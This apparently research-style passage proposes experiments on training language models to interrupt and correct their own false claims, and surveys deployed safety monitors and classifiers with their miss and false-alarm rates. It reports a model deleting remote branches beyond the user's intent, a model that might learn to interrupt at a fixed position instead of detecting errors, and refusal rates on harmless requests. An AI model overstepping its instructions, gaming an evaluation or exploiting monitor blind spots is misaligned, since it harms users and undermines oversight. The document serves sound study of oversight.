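Vermillion proposes testing the curriculum first on invented facts, so that software can check every claim. The model receives records from a database of fictional people, cities, organisations, books and dates, and answers questions about those records. Any claim that the records don't support counts as false. The experiment provokes false claims in four ways, shown here with the Varden example.

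| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Leave out a fact and ask for a confident answer | The record gives no date for *The Salt Road* |
| Supply the wrong record | The question is about Varden, but the record describes another novelist |
| Encourage guessing | The prompt tells the model to use its memory if the record is incomplete |
| Use nearly identical entries | Two novelists differ only in the year of their first novel |

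The experiment compares four models. The first has no special training. The second is trained only to confess after an answer, the third is also trained to correct itself before its turn ends, and the fourth is trained to do both and to interrupt itself. The interruption examples use the four positions described earlier, from just before the false claim to near the end of the answer.

Latency runs from the start of the false claim to the first valid response to it. That can be a correction, an interrupt, an expression of doubt, another search of the database or a refusal to go beyond the records. This broad definition makes sense when the date is missing, because the model then has no right answer to give. But it favours a model that hedges in every sentence, so the same responses should count as false alarms when the records support the claim. Vermillion similarly requires latency to fall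 without more hedging, more refusals or less accuracy on clean questions.

The experiment varies answer length, the kind of fact and where in the sentence the error occurs, to make timing harder to guess. The final test uses new kinds of records, new prompt formats and clean lookalikes, which resemble the failures but contain only supported claims. For example, the record could lack Varden's birthplace when the question asks only for the novel's date. A model that learned to interrupt whenever a field is missing would interrupt unnecessarily.

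The experiment still needs a model trained only on interruption. It also needs a control for the amount of training, because each model has had more training than the one before. The control could be another model given the same amount of training on ordinary correct answers.

### Has the model only learned when to interrupt?

If most false claims in the training data come in the second sentence, a model can learn to interrupt there without recognising any error. Vermillion's test for this uses hidden states from four moments: before any relevant content, just before the false claim, during it and after the answer. The tester trains a probe on complete answers to distinguish those the model later confesses to from the rest, then applies it to the earlier moments after each training stage. If interrupts move earlier but the probe can't detect the failure any earlier, Vermillion concludes that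 the model has more likely learned when to interrupt than how to recognise errors.

That conclusion doesn't follow if the information was already readable early on before training. De Negri and colleagues found this for repetition in two unmodified models. Their probes raised the first alarm before repetition began in 66% of the repetitive responses from Apertus and 59% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 25% and 34% for random alarms. In models like these, training could make interrupts faster by teaching the model to use a signal it already had. This would fit Vermillion's own claim that models have an unused ability to monitor themselves.

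A probe can also miss information that the hidden states contain, as the earlier work on reasoning failures showed. Training changes those states, so a probe fitted to the confession model may work badly on a later model. The tester should fit a new probe at each stage as well as reusing the old one.

The opposite result, in which a probe can detect the failure earlier, wouldn't prove that the model recognizes the failure either. A model that plans to interrupt in the second sentence must represent that plan, and the probe could detect the plan instead of the error. A probe could also predict the failure from the prompt alone, because a missing date is visible before the model writes its first word. To prevent this, the tester can compare successful and failed answers to the same prompt.

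Training can also make a failure easier for a probe to detect without giving much earlier warning. De Negri and colleagues trained adapters together with some of their probes. On Apertus, this raised the share of tokens flagged in the 256 positions before the onset from 19% to 52%, but it also raised the share flagged before that window from 6% to 35%. The first alarm preceded the onset in 70% of cases, up from 66%. Those adapters served only the probe, so interrupt training may affect hidden states differently.

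Changing the text and checking where the interrupt occurs would be a more direct test. The table shows the expected results if the false date in the long Varden answer is at token 120.

| Text given to the model | If it recognises the error | If it has learned a position |
|---|---|---|
| False date at token 120 | Interrupts soon after 120 | Interrupts near 120 |
| True date at token 120 | Doesn't interrupt | Interrupts near 120 |
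| 100 correct tokens added before the false date | Interrupts soon after 220 | Interrupts near 120 |

This test needs no probe, and it would also expose a model that interrupts at every date. Hidden states can still help explain a good result. If removing the direction associated with failures stops the interrupts but leaves the rest of the answer normal, the interrupts probably depend on that direction.

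### Controls for a convincing study

Blocking the interrupt in a trained model shows how much the model relies on it. In the backtracking experiment, blocking it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1% to 18%. But blocking also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, so the study should also train a second model on the same material with the interrupts removed.

The tests should include both errors that the tester inserted and errors that the model made itself. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes a useful design for inserted errors. Each model solves the problems normally, then continues from its own reasoning with an error added, then from another model's reasoning with an error added. The first condition shows how many problems each model can solve without an added error, and the last gives every model the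 same errors to correct. Both inserted and self-made errors should be tested with faulty passages of different lengths, since weaker models recover much less often after long ones.

Results on invented failures can be too optimistic. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews risky actions before they run. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic cases but 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In one of Anthropic's examples of such behaviour, the model deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction. The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%, but even 9% is higher than the synthetic rate. OpenAI reports that it built tests from failures in real use, and that improving its models'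 scores on them made the models safer in production.

Equal compute matters because an interrupting model often writes more. If it uses 30% more tokens per question, the comparison model should get 30% more too, perhaps to produce extra answers and choose among them. The total should include the compute used by any monitor. The simple probes that De Negri and colleagues tested need no extra pass through the model, but their probes with adapters need a second pass through the adapted layers.

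A study should also test kinds of failure absent from training, such as invented names or broken word limits when the model was trained on false dates. Detection may slow before it becomes less accurate. On prompts from new sources, the simple probes for Llama and Mistral still caught almost every repetitive response and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of healthy ones. But the first alarm came before the repetition began in only 20% of cases for Llama and 12% for Mistral, compared with 59% and 26% on familiar sources. The failure was still repetition, so a new kind of failure would probably be harder to detect.

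Finally, the model should do as well as before on ordinary work. The fourth measure covers clean answers to the test questions, but not damage elsewhere, such as the collapse in Gemma's mathematics score after detection training. The study needs general tests of accuracy, safety and helpfulness before and after each stage.

### Figures from deployed models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published correction latency for any deployed model, measured from when the failure begins, or a false-alarm rate for trained interrupts. The closest figures are for separate classifiers that can stop the model.

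OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read hidden states during generation. When harmful text seems likely, the system pauses the output while a second check determines whether to block it or let it continue. If the classifiers raise a false alarm and the second check corrects it, the user experiences only a short delay. On deliberately difficult examples, the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI does not report the false-alarm rate or the length of the delay alongside these figures.

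SecureBio measured both kinds of error in a test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. If 2% of requests deserved refusal, about 26% of Astra's refusals would be warranted. The test counts the model's own refusals together with the monitor's blocks, so it doesn't measure the monitor alone.

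Astra also has a monitor for unauthorised actions, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, but does not say how often. When this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, while a task run through the API stops. A false alarm can therefore be much more disruptive in the API than in ChatGPT or Codex.

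Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Some of those refusals were presumably justified, so the false-alarm rate should be lower. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how a lightweight probe of the model's hidden states screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which adds about 1% to the compute required.

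besthub.dev reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's automatic mode on 10,000 real requests. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 actions in a long session, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 55%. A false alarm may do little harm, because Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. Anthropic does not say how often the safer way succeeds, which would correspond to a repair rate.
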